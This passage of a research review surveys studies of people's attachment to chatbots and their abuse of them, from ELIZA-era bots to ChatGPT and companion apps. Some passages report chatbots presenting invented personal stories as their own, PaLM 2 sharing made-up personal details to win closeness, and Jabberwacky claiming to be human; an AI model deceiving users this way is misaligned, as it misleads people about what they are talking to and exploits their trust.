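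Users' bond with the software did not weaken in either group between days 7 and 27, even though the plain version made no small talk. The relational behaviour may have strengthened the bond a little.

Laura's friendliness did not get people to exercise more. In the last nine days of the programme, people with the relational version walked 9,523 steps a day, compared with 10,435 for those with the plain version and 9,052 for those without a coach. None of these differences was significant. Every group became more active during the month and less active once it ended. Among the least active participants, those with either version of Laura reached 30 minutes of exercise on 5.7 days a week, compared with 3.4 for those without her. But the researchers singled out this group of about 45 people after the study had begun, so the result needs repeating.

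Bickmore and Picard hoped that a better relationship would lead to more exercise because psychotherapy patients with a stronger alliance with their therapists tend to do better. They suggest that a bond may not be enough without more agreement on tasks and goals, or that the trial was too small and short. It is also possible that improvement makes patients like their therapists more, in which case building a bond with a coach would do little for users' fitness.

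Most of the participants the researchers interviewed found Laura repetitive at some point, although the scripts varied from day to day. One had been very motivated at first, "because I thought that every response was a new response", but lost interest once the replies became predictable. Another said "I don't know if she cared about me", but was happy because the coaching had worked. Like the ELIZA users Turkle watched, this person had no illusions about the program.

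In a later trial, Bickmore and his colleagues gave an exercise coach stories to tell so that it would be less dull. The coach presented the stories to some users as its own experiences and to others as those of people it knew. Users who heard them in the first person enjoyed the conversations more and completed more of them, and they didn't rate the coach as any more dishonest. PaLM 2 similarly made strangers feel close to it by sharing invented personal details.

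### Seven conversations with Mitsuku

Mitsuku was a chatbot that used the same kind of rules as A.L.I.C.E., and by 2018 it had won the Loebner Prize for the best social chatbot four times. Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis of Tilburg University tested whether people could become friends with it. They had 118 people, mostly students, talk to it seven times over three weeks and fill in a questionnaire after each conversation.

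As people had more conversations with the chatbot Mitsuku, their ratings of qualities that help friendships grow, such as intimacy and empathy, fell. They felt little friendship with it. Novelty made the first conversation more appealing, but people then found Mitsuku predictable and less enjoyable.

Van Zundert (2019), in *Interview on chatbots*, asked Croes and Antheunis what had gone wrong. They said participants were impressed at first by how funny Mitsuku was and how much it knew, but then noticed that it repeated itself, barely remembered earlier chats and gave some incomprehensible or inappropriate replies. The researchers also thought Mitsuku harmed the friendship by often reminding people that it was a robot, though they accepted that these reminders were important.

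The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the decline Mitsuku caused. Seven assigned conversations with a human stranger might also have become tiresome, especially for busy young people who already have friends. But the participants' complaints were specific and matched known weaknesses of rule-based programs.

People who had chosen their chatbot gave a different account. In *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships*, Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 25 users of the companion app Replika over 12 weeks and found that their relationships with the bot formed gradually, helped by the variety of things they could do with it. Replika was more capable than Mitsuku, but its users had also wanted a companion from the start.

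### How a script could keep a bond

Laura was in some ways more limited than Mitsuku, since her users chose their replies from menus and couldn't type their own. But the menus meant that she never misunderstood anyone. Her writers knew every possible reply in advance and could prepare a sensible response to each, whereas Mitsuku had to respond to whatever people typed. Bickmore had earlier let people speak freely to another animated character. Although a human secretly interpreted what they said, people felt that the character wasn't really listening, because her replies came from a fixed list.

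Laura's users also had a reason to return besides her company. They wanted to exercise, and she could ask each day how it had gone. People expect a coach to ask about yesterday's walk every day, but would find the same question tedious from a friend. Mitsuku offered only conversation, so users had no other reason to return once it became dull. Laura's writers needed only 30 short dialogues, and they could store a few facts, such as whether someone liked to exercise with a friend, and use them at the right moment.

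The timing of the questionnaires may explain some of the contrast. Croes and Antheunis measured people's reactions after the first conversation, when novelty had its greatest effect, while Bickmore and Picard first measured users' bond with Laura on day 7. If enthusiasm for Laura dropped in the first few days, their scores would have missed it. Nobody has randomly assigned people to a scripted coach or an open-ended scripted chatbot and measured both groups from the start. Clear tasks and controlled input are still the most likely explanation for Laura's steadier results, because they prevented the failures that Mitsuku's users complained about.

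### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Large language models rarely repeat themselves word for word or misread an ordinary sentence, so users' bond with them might not fade as it did with Mitsuku. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest trials of this kind, in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 adults talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

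The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and separately to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. At the end, they measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic (compulsive or harmful) use.

The first version of the paper reported several effects of these conditions. For example, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, after the researchers adjusted for how long each person had used the chatbot. This adjustment is risky because the condition affected how long people used it. They spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Comparing people who used the chatbot for six minutes a day therefore means comparing typical voice users with unusually keen typists, which undoes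 some of the benefit of random assignment.

The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. About 327 people used each of text, neutral voice and engaging voice, which gave the trial an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations between any two of them. A large average effect of voice is therefore unlikely, at least at about five minutes of use a day.

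People who chose to use the chatbot for longer did worse on all four measures. This doesn't show that heavy use causes loneliness, because the researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but it can't account for changes during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week would probably have become lonelier and also talked to ChatGPT more.

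The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the slight average fall in loneliness over the four weeks might have happened anyway. OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), acknowledges this limitation and notes that assigning topics and voices probably reduced emotional use.

### Liking a chatbot less and missing it more

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested how a chatbot's warmth affects attachment. They adjusted the internal activity of a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to produce five versions ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of their own and showed interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version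 for 20 short conversations over four weeks.

In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference was only 4 points, because the warm versions had lost about 3 points over the month and the cold ones had gained slightly more. Language models therefore show a decline similar to Mitsuku's, but it is slight and affects charm more than usefulness, since helpfulness ratings stayed stable for both versions.

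Attachment, however, increased. Each week participants rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended, and these ratings rose by about 2 points a week. People with warm versions were sadder throughout, by 6 points on average. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists also find in addiction. But most of the rise came in the final week, when people knew they were about to lose access, which could have made them sadder even if they weren't becoming more dependent.

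At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% did. In a parallel study of people who had talked to it only once, about 28% did, based on the published odds ratio of 2.02. So good manners may account for well over half of the goodbyes, which suggests that people are still somewhat polite to computers, as Nass's group had reported.

Kirk and colleagues found that a month of conversations with a warm model gave no measurable benefit to emotional or social health over a month with a cold one. Their participants also felt less understood as the weeks passed, whereas those in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues felt slightly more understood over time. The difference may come from the models, since Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, which was far smaller than the leading models at the time. It may instead come from how often people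 used them, since Kirk and colleagues' participants talked to the model every weekday rather than every other day.

Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a model that could draw on their earlier chats. These participants clearly noticed the memory but did not like the model more. This suggests that a chatbot does not need a good memory for people to grow fond of it, though four weeks may be too short for shared history to matter. Mitsuku's users had complained about its poor memory, but its repetition and strange replies may have put them off more.

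### Who keeps coming back

Seeking contact is half of the definition of attachment, and the best test of it is whether people keep talking to a chatbot once nobody requires them to. Li and her colleagues assigned each of 296 first-semester students to text another student, chat with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Afterwards, the students who had texted a person were the most likely to continue, followed by Sam's users and then the journal writers.

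Only the students who texted a person became less lonely. The chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students were in a better mood after talking to it than after journaling. But after two weeks, the students who talked to Sam were as lonely as those who kept journals. Li suspects that people also need to give support, and the students responded with care more often when their partner was human.

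In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no significant overall effect on their social lives. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) notes that, four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

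People who sought out a companion chatbot for themselves are much more likely to keep using it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of these, 331 were still using it. When this group described their chatbots, 52% mentioned some form of companionship at the start, and 66% did a year later.

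This is the strongest evidence that the decline Croes and Antheunis saw no longer holds, because the same people described a more companionable relationship after a year. But it leaves out the 108 people who had quit, as well as the 743 who never answered the second survey and may have lost interest too. Measuring attachment only among those who stay can overstate it. People who used the app mainly for companionship were no more likely to stay than other users. How intensively people used it was a much better predictor.

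Zhang and colleagues found that people who kept up heavier or more personal use spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. The associations were small, and the researchers measured time with others and well-being in the same survey, so they can't tell which changed first. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn tried to separate cause and effect by surveying about 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question, increased chatbot use predicted more loneliness later. With a broader measure of social connection, they found only the reverse, that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. They describe their analysis as exploratory and advise caution.

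Very lonely people may benefit more than typical volunteers. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, reports that severely lonely Chinese students who used Replika became less lonely over five months than students who received standard psychological support. Dunn suggested to UBC News that chatbot companions might be valuable for isolated people, such as some elderly adults, who have fewer chances to meet people than first-year students do.

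### When a chatbot changes or disappears

Bickmore and Picard's participants knew from the start that Laura would leave after a month. Users of commercial chatbots usually get less warning. In February 2023 the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play from the app, and users complained that their companions had become cold or seemed like different people. In March it restored the feature for people who had joined before the change.

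Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, cite research in which changes of this kind provoked intense grief and anger, much as the end of a human relationship does. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises a study by Laestadius and colleagues in which Replika users similarly reported feelings of loss when the company's decisions altered or ended the relationship. Laestadius and colleagues set out to study harm from emotional dependence, so they can describe what such a loss is like but not how many users feel it.

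In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and some users protested that they had lost a friend or partner. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, but it retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. *CoMPASS* (2026), which presents a test of how language models respond to emotionally dependent users, cites an analysis of a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. That analysis documents grief over such model changes.

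These reactions are better evidence of attachment than anything in the short experiments, because people were distressed at losing a particular partner even though a more capable replacement was available. But some of the anger had more ordinary causes. Replika's subscribers had paid for a feature that disappeared, and some ChatGPT users had built their work around GPT-4o. Customers also protest when a company changes a recipe, so a user's statement that they mourned the old model or couldn't stop thinking about it is much stronger evidence than a complaint or a cancelled subscription.

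Forums also attract the users who care most. The AI companion communities that Chu and colleagues examined skewed young and male and shared many members with mental-health forums. The researchers analysed more than 30,000 screenshots of conversations, but users had chosen which ones to post, and each typically showed about five messages. People who tried Replika briefly and forgot about it would not appear in this sample.

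Fang and colleagues' trial used GPT-4o, the model whose withdrawal caused so much grief. After a week with it, participants' emotional dependence averaged 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. The model could inspire strong attachment in some people, but adults assigned to talk to it for a study felt hardly any.

### How many users are attached

Companionship is a fairly common use of AI. Before their trial began, Kirk and colleagues asked their participants, a representative sample of British adults, whether they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. A third had, mostly with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. These figures put a rough upper limit on how many people are attached to AI, since someone who asked ChatGPT for comfort once after a bad day is not attached to it.

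Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting rose or fell during the month. For 23% of them, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a sign of "dependency formation". This figure should not be read as a rate of dependence, because if ratings drifted at random, about a quarter of participants would end up in each of the four possible combinations. The difference between groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern.

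About 42% of the users who stayed on Character.AI for a year described their chatbot as a supportive companion, and 3.6% described it as a romantic or intimate partner. These descriptions alone don't establish that users would be distressed to lose the bot. One would also expect attachment to be common in this group, since they were the most loyal users of an app designed for such relationships.

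OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT are far lower. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment in their messages. This figure excludes anyone whose attachment doesn't show in what they type, and it depends on where OpenAI set the threshold. The same share would be one or two people in a trial the size of Fang and colleagues', but it was more than a million of the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. When OpenAI announced the final retirement of GPT-4o, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, though most users couldn't choose it because they didn't pay.

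## Conversation logs and the abuse of public chatbots

The people in these trials had agreed to take part in research and knew that somebody might read what they typed, which gave them a reason to be polite. Most users of public chatbots were anonymous and unsupervised, and could leave whenever they liked. Their conversation logs contain a good deal of behaviour that laboratory experiments rarely recorded, including insults, threats and sexual harassment.

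In *Stupid computer! Abuse and social identities*, Antonella De Angeli and Rollo Carpenter examined logs from Jabberwacky, Carpenter's public chatbot, which replied with lines that earlier users had typed. De Angeli, who studied human-computer interaction at the University of Manchester, had previously asked a small group of people to talk to a chatbot for a week and hand in their logs. She noticed some verbal abuse in those logs, but it was rarer and milder than the abuse in Jabberwacky's.

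Logs contain almost no information about the person typing. Researchers usually don't know the user's age or sex, whether the user was joking, or whether two conversations came from the same person. Sometimes they can't tell whether the user knew the other party was a program.

### One day of Jabberwacky

In *I hate you! Disinhibition with virtual partners*, De Angeli and Brahnam (2008) reported that 10% of the word stems in Jabberwacky's logs were abusive and that about 11% of the sample concerned hard-core sex. Disinhibition means saying things to a partner that one would hold back in ordinary company. De Angeli's earlier paper with Carpenter contains the same two figures and explains how she got them.

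She and Carpenter chose Monday, 22 November 2004, when the server recorded 716 visits to the chat page. They deleted 200 visits that had produced no conversation and took 146 conversations from the rest, including all 103 in which the user had typed more than 20 messages and a random selection of the shorter ones. They then discarded ten conversations that were mostly in other languages.

Next they reduced the users' words to stems, so that "insulted" and "insulting" both count as "insult", which gave 2,625 different stems. They kept only the nouns, adjectives and main verbs that users had typed at least ten times. About a tenth of the remaining 147 stems were insulting or offensive.

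The F word came ninth on the list with 70 uses, compared with 86 for "love". Users called Jabberwacky a liar 22 times and stupid 19 times. They tended to call it a liar when it contradicted itself. De Angeli and Carpenter see this as anthropomorphism, since lying requires an intention to deceive. That may be right, but people can also call an object such as a bathroom scale a liar without believing it intends to deceive them.

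In 14 conversations the main subject was sex, and harsh abuse was normal in these. Carpenter had designed Jabberwacky without any information about sex. When one user proposed it, the chatbot asked whether they would like to "debate it philosophically". Users still carried on for ten messages on average.

De Angeli and Brahnam also found that users kept trying to work out who was human and who was a machine, and tested what the bot could understand. Jabberwacky must have encouraged this, since it often claimed to be human and accused the user of being a robot. Users also ignored ordinary rules of conversation, such as staying relevant and being clear. De Angeli and Brahnam concluded that CASA needs qualifying, because people treat a talking computer as something between an object and a person.

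Chatbot logs alone cannot show whether users would have been politer to a human. *Real conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hill, Ford and Farreras, 2015) compared 100 conversations with Cleverbot, Jabberwacky's successor, with 100 instant-messaging conversations between people. Users sent Cleverbot more than twice as many messages as people sent each other, but the messages were shorter, used a narrower vocabulary and contained more profanity. This is evidence that people talk differently to a bot, but people mostly send instant messages to someone they know, whereas Cleverbot's users were anonymous. A comparison with conversations between anonymous strangers would be fairer, and the difference in profanity would probably be smaller.

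### Shares of words, messages, conversations and users

"10% of stems" means that about 15 of the 147 entries on a list of common words were abusive, regardless of how often users typed them, not that one word in ten was abusive. The 136 English conversations averaged about 41 user messages each, or roughly 5,600 in total. At about five words per message, that is 28,000 words. On that estimate, the F word was about one word in 400. Even if all 15 abusive stems had been that common, they would have made up less than 4% of the words.

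The figure for sex also depends on whether one counts conversations or messages. The 14 conversations were about 10% of the 136 (De Angeli and Carpenter give 11%). At ten messages each, they contained only about 140 messages, or 2.5% of the total. A writer could choose either figure, depending on whether they wanted to shock or reassure readers.

De Angeli and Carpenter's sample underrepresented short conversations. They took every long conversation but only 43 of the shorter ones, of which there may have been about 400. Conversations about sex averaged ten messages, so most of them must have been short, and they probably made up more than 11% of all the conversations that day.

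A classroom study shows how much higher the share of abusive users can be. In *When sex, drugs, and violence enter the classroom*, Veletsianos, Scharber and Doering (2008) analysed what pupils aged 14 and 15 typed to Joan, an animated woman whom their geography software presented as an expert. The pupils had to find the best site for a new hospital in San Francisco and could ask Joan questions. About half of the 59 pupils in the two classes used her on each of two days. The researchers classed a message as unacceptable at school if it was sexually explicit or flirtatious, contained swearing, or mentioned drugs or violence.

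| What is counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Messages that were sexually explicit | 7% (52 of 745) |
| Messages that were unacceptable at school | 16% (116 of 745) |
| Pupils who sent a sexually explicit message on day 1 | 44% (11 of 25) |
| Pupils who sent a sexually explicit message on day 2 | 38% (10 of 26) |
| Messages that were not about the assignment | 95% (707 of 745) |

The pupils who sent explicit messages each sent only two or three a day, so these messages were a small share of the total but came from a large share of the class. If two pupils had written all 52, the share of messages would have been the same, but the teacher would have had only those two to deal with instead of a large part of the class.

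These figures help to explain the claim, common in articles about chatbots, that 10% to 50% of interactions with them are abusive. The claim comes from Sheryl Brahnam, De Angeli's co-author, in an interview with Faggella (*Calling Siri Names?*). She defined abuse as either words that would be inappropriate between people or any use of the interface for something other than its purpose, such as treating a teaching agent as anything but a teacher. Under the second part of this definition, a pupil who asked Joan about her favourite colour was abusing her, and 95% of the messages in the geography lessons would count as abuse.

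Siegel, in *The Ethical Implications of the Chatbot User Experience*, repeats the range without the definition, so readers will naturally take it to mean that up to half of all conversations contain insults or harassment. It is also unclear whether an "interaction" in Brahnam's figure is a message or a conversation. Joan's two days in the classroom could yield almost any number between 7% and 95%, so a range of 10% to 50% with no unit is very weak evidence of how people behave.

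Even a careful dataset can give a misleading rate of abuse. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser (2021), in *ConvAbuse*, had gender studies students label abuse in messages to three chatbots. One was a copy of ELIZA that a Slovenian research institute kept online, with logs from 2002 to 2007. Of the labels given to messages from ELIZA's users, 21% indicated abuse, compared with 27% for Alana, a voice chatbot on Amazon's Alexa, and 7% for CarbonBot, which sold carbon offsets on Facebook Messenger.

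ELIZA's abuse rate was three times CarbonBot's, but the two rates aren't comparable because the messages were selected differently. To get plenty of abuse for training detection software, the researchers drew many of the ELIZA and Alana messages from conversations that contained words from lists of profanities and slurs. They labelled every CarbonBot message because it had few users. Only CarbonBot's 7% is close to a real rate, and it includes messages that the labellers considered merely impolite. The dataset is better evidence about the kind of abuse. In 92% of abusive cases the target was the system itself, and the most common types were sexual harassment (40%), sexism (19%) and insults to the system's intelligence (12%).

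Amanda Cercas Curry had earlier read transcripts from the Alexa project to look for technical faults, and was disturbed to find users threatening the bot with rape. The magazine New Statesman (2021) reported that about 5% of interactions with Alexa were abusive, and that the share was much higher for Kuki, the chatbot formerly called Mitsuku.

### Female bots, and a man who courted Julia

In *Gender affordances of conversational agents*, Brahnam and De Angeli (2012) compared logs from nine chatbots. Three had a male body on screen, three had a female body, two were identified as male or female only in text, and one looked like a robot. They compiled a dictionary of sexual slang and derogatory terms and counted how often users typed them. Users swore at the female bots more, gave them more sexual attention, both open and veiled, and applied negative stereotypes to them more often. The bot's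 gender affected the way users talked more than the topics they discussed.

With only nine bots, one unusually provocative character could affect the result, so an experiment that changes only the bot's appearance is more reliable. Silvervarg and colleagues (2012) compared female, male and androgynous versions of a character that school pupils taught in a maths game. Pupils abused the female version most and the male version least. Few asked the androgynous character whether it was a boy or a girl, so leaving its sex unclear did not seem to bother them much.

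The evidence from ConvAbuse supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Alana, which had a female name and voice, received more sexual harassment and sexist abuse than ELIZA, which had only a female name, or CarbonBot, which had neither. The researchers suggest that a name alone may not be enough to evoke a stereotype. But Alana's users were also in America, spoke aloud instead of typing, and used the system more than a decade after most of ELIZA's users did. Any of these differences could have affected the amount of abuse.

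There is much less evidence about who abuses chatbots. Veletsianos and colleagues could not tell which of Joan's pupils were boys, and most public logs don't record the user's age.

Readers of a log can also misjudge what the user thinks they are abusing. From 1990, Michael Mauldin, known online as Fuzzy, ran a program called Julia in MUDs, text-based virtual worlds where players typed commands to move between rooms and talk. Julia gave directions, passed on messages and remembered who had been online. Many regulars knew she was a program and were fond of her. One of them, a programmer, said she missed Julia when the program was offline for maintenance.

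Leonard Foner's *A sociological look at muds, Julia, and those who interact with her* reprints part of a log from July 1992 in which a player he calls Barry spent 13 days trying to seduce the chatbot Julia. Barry asked whether she was a virgin, what she looked like and whether she would come to his room. Julia told him that she was 5 feet 9 with platinum blond hair. When his questions matched none of her rules, she replied that her map wasn't working. He repeatedly asked how she could answer so fast, and twice suspected that she was artificial. On the last day other players told him that she ran on macros, but he still didn't seem to understand.

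A researcher counting sexual messages to bots would include Barry's, but he mostly thought he was harassing a woman. His behaviour is therefore poor evidence that talking to a machine makes people lose their inhibitions, and better evidence of how some men in MUDs treated anyone with a female name. According to Mauldin, Julia got a lot of this kind of attention. The same doubt applies to abuse of Jabberwacky, which often told its users that it was human.

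Foner also interviewed a new player, Lara, who at first took Julia for a tiresome person obsessed with hockey and wondered sympathetically whether she had Down's syndrome. When Julia began to repeat herself, Lara realised that she was a robot. She then quizzed Julia on subjects that she might know nothing about and tried slang on her. Lara told Foner that she felt intimidated by machines and wanted to prove that her own knowledge wasn't "lower" than Julia's. She never insulted Julia, but she stopped being patient with her, and this change is easier to attribute to the discovery that Julia was a machine than anything in Barry's log is.

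### Why people abuse chatbots

De Angeli and Carpenter attribute the abuse to status: users see themselves as the master and the bot as a slave, so they reassert their status when it talks back. One user called Jabberwacky a slave and demanded its name in capital letters. When Joan corrected a pupil's grammar, the pupil told her not to and then called her a whore. Lara's account also supports this explanation, since she admitted wanting to feel superior. But De Angeli and Carpenter go too far in arguing that abuse may be the social norm in this setting rather than antisocial behaviour. Brahnam told Faggella that many people are very polite to conversational agents, and most of the messages in these logs were not abusive. Status also doesn't explain why female bots get more sexual abuse than male ones, since both are machines.

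Joan's logs are evidence against frustration as the explanation for abuse, although most designers would think of it first. Joan mostly failed to help with the assignment. When a pupil asked how to get an overlay map, she answered, "Try telling them your feelings." Yet pupils responded negatively to only 7.9% of such failures, or about three cases. Usually they stopped asking or changed the subject. Frustration may matter more when people badly need an answer, which these pupils evidently didn't.

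Many users were testing the bot. Veletsianos and colleagues sorted messages into educational questions, social remarks and tests of Joan's abilities, such as asking her what 5 times 5 is. Of the 745 messages, 38 were educational and 287 social, which leaves 420, more than half, as tests. A rude remark can also be a test, since it is a quick way to find out whether a program is designed to object to rudeness. This would explain why abuse often comes early in a conversation, before users have had time to get frustrated with the bot.

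Other users treat abuse as a game or a fantasy. Some of SmarterChild's users swore at it to see which prepared reply they would get. Ilya Eckstein, whose company made voice assistants, told Quartz that some users acted out violent fantasies of control, while a small number were lonely and tried hard to start a relationship (*Virtual assistants spend much of their time fending off sexual harassment*). A third of conversations with his company's bots had no practical purpose. Software that searches for sexual words could fail to distinguish a lonely user's messages from a harasser's.

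People act on all of these motives more easily when there are no consequences. *Effects of anonymity, invisibility, and lack of eye-contact on toxic online disinhibition* explains that psychologists use the term toxic disinhibition for online aggression that people would not show in a similar situation offline. Joan's pupils were in a classroom and could have faced detention for saying such things to a teacher, but their teachers could not read the transcripts. Veletsianos and colleagues suggest telling pupils that teachers will read the transcripts and seeing whether the abuse stops. De Angeli's volunteers handed in milder logs, which suggests that the abuse would drop considerably.

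But a lack of consequences can't fully explain the abuse, because it removes a deterrent without giving users a motive, and plenty of anonymous users never type an insult. Testing and showing off seem the most likely motives for Joan's pupils, and both were safe with no teacher watching. Adults who return to a bot night after night to threaten it probably have other motives, which logs alone are unlikely to reveal.

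### Abuse in the logs of language models

Researchers now have far larger logs, but most use them to measure toxic language rather than abuse of the bot. The difference matters because people ask language models to write things, and a user who requests an erotic story has typed something a filter will flag without mistreating the model.

*WildChat* (2024) presents logs from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for sharing their conversations. One automatic detector flagged 6.05% of user messages and another 8.12%, but they agreed on only 3.73%. The first detector labeled 88.5% of its flagged messages sexual, so it flagged about 0.7% of all user messages for anything else. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) contains 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Claude and three other services had made public, up to October 2025. Two detectors flagged 2.9% and 4.1%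 of its user messages. However, people choose what to share, and few would publish a conversation in which they harassed a chatbot.

In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) make the most careful attempt to isolate abuse of the model. They used two detectors to examine 777,453 English conversations from a website where people tried out and compared 25 models. One detector searched for phrases aimed at the assistant, such as insults, threats and commands to ignore its rules. The other was OpenAI's general filter for toxic content. At least one of them flagged 4.96% of user messages.

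The researchers then had a language model judge samples of the flagged messages, and many turned out to be false alarms. When only the toxicity filter had detected harassment or hate, the content was aimed at the assistant in 8.1% of cases. In most of the others, users were asking the model to produce something toxic, such as a racist joke. After correcting for such errors, Zeng and colleagues put mistreatment of the assistant at 0.90% of user messages. That still includes attempts to override the model's rules and to pressure it into sexual content, so the share of plain insults and threats was lower.

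| Logs | Where the conversations came from | Share of user messages |
|---|---|---|
| *WildChat* | Free access to ChatGPT | 6.05% or 8.12% toxic |
| Yan and colleagues | Links that users had made public | 2.9% or 4.1% toxic |
| Zeng and colleagues | A site for comparing models | 4.96% flagged, 0.90% after correction |

The 0.90% figure could also be too low. One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found hostility or pressure of some kind in four. The sample is too small for a reliable rate, but it suggests that the detectors missed many such messages.

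The difference between 0.90% and the 10% from Jabberwacky doesn't show that people have become kinder to chatbots. The first figure is a share of messages and the second a share of entries in a word list, and the definitions of abuse differ. Language models also receive many purely practical messages, which Jabberwacky did not. If 50 people a day insult a chatbot and a million others ask it to fix their code, the rate of abuse is tiny even if those 50 behave no better than Jabberwacky's users did.

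Differences between the modern figures are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Zeng and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which users sent harassing content ranged from 0.54% for one model to 7.21% for another. Most of this difference was already present in users' first messages, so it came mainly from who chose each model or what they had heard about it. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots talked to people who had posted toxic comments online, and 21% of the conversations involved hostility or trolling. That rate applies to a group selected for past toxic behavior. It also depended on the bot, as the share of hostile conversations fell from 29% in the first round to 11% in the second, after the researchers changed the bot's approach.

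Chu and colleagues found that users of companion apps were usually the first to introduce harassment and violent or sexual language. Jabberwacky could only change the subject, but the companion bots often played along, in about 45% of cases of harassment and 60% to 70% of cases of sexual or violent language. Users chose which of these conversations to post, so the sample can't be used to estimate how common abuse is either. Tests such as *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (2026) can't be used for this because their abusive prompts were written to examine how models should and do answer abuse.

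Patterns within a single set of logs are more trustworthy than the overall rates because the detectors and website stay the same. Zeng and colleagues found that attempts to override a model's rules were most common in the first message, which fits the idea that people arrive intending to test the model. Insults and threats became more common as conversations went on, rising from 0.53% of second messages to 1.25% of twelfth messages in conversations with at least twelve user messages. This rise looks like frustration, which seemed to matter so little to Joan's pupils.

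Users were also more often hostile after the model apologised (3.16% of next messages, against 1.66% otherwise). An apology without a better answer may well annoy people, but models also apologise more when a conversation is already going badly. The logs date from 2023, when models made many more mistakes, so current users may have less to be frustrated about.

### Whether it is wrong to abuse a bot

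The early debate was about whether abusing a chatbot harms the abuser or other people, since nobody in it thought that insults could hurt Jabberwacky's feelings. *Ethical implications of verbal disinhibition with conversational agents* (De Angeli, 2009) describes an exchange between three British academics. Blay Whitby wanted professional bodies for computing to take a position urgently, because violence towards human-looking machines might desensitise people to violence in general. Alan Dix supported him, arguing that if we think an artificial pet can teach a child to care for others, we should also accept that a machine which encourages cruelty can do damage.

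Harold Thimbleby replied that the concern was sentimental. He thought robots did not yet affect society enough to need special rules. He compared the abuse of robots with misuses of technology that do serious harm, such as those that cause global warming or the failure to wear seat belts. He also argued that some abuse of machines is useful, since engineers learn from testing robots to destruction.

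Thimbleby's comparison with global warming is a good argument about priorities, but it doesn't show that abusing chatbots is acceptable, and it has no bearing on whether shouting at Joan makes a pupil crueller. His stronger point is that the machines were not sentient. Whitby's case therefore depends entirely on the empirical claim that abusing them harms people, and there is little evidence for that.

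Siegel cites studies in which people who vented their anger became more aggressive towards others. Much abuse of chatbots isn't angry, though, and Joan's pupils seem to have been enjoying themselves. The closest comparison is probably with violent video games, whose effects researchers have disputed for decades. De Angeli adds that female bots may slow the decline of sexist stereotypes. The study of nine chatbots shows that users bring such stereotypes to their conversations, but it doesn't show that the conversations strengthen them. In *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?*, Lima and Morisseau treat the idea that female-voiced assistants encourage abuse and sexism as an assumption that still needs examining.

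Logs can't show whether abusing chatbots makes people treat others worse, because someone who is rude to both may have been rude to begin with. A proper test would randomly assign people to bots that tolerate insults or bots that don't, then measure how they treat other people over several months. Until someone runs that test, Thimbleby's scepticism about desensitisation seems reasonable, at least for adults. Children are a harder case because they are still learning how to treat others, and the pupils in Joan's classroom learned that they could harass a woman on a screen without consequences.

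Abuse aimed at chatbots can also harm people more directly, without any desensitisation. Siegel used to answer customers' questions through online chat, and people who took her and her colleagues for bots swore at them. Some customers insulted them before asking anything. Barry made the opposite mistake and took Julia, a bot, for a person. Now that language models write as fluently as customer-service staff, people who abuse what they take to be a bot will sometimes be abusing a human being.

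## Company records of instant-messaging bots

SmarterChild, an instant-messaging bot that ActiveBuddy launched in 2001, talked to about 250,000 people a day at its peak, according to a 2003 New York Times article cited in The A.V. Club's *The oral history of Radiohead’s GooglyMinotaur, a chatbot ahead of its time*. By comparison, Jabberwacky's chat page had 716 visits on the day that De Angeli and Carpenter sampled. ActiveBuddy's staff read the raw logs to decide what to write next. Outsiders mostly have to rely on what the founders and employees told reporters, sometimes while selling the product and sometimes fifteen years later.

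### An information service that people used for chat

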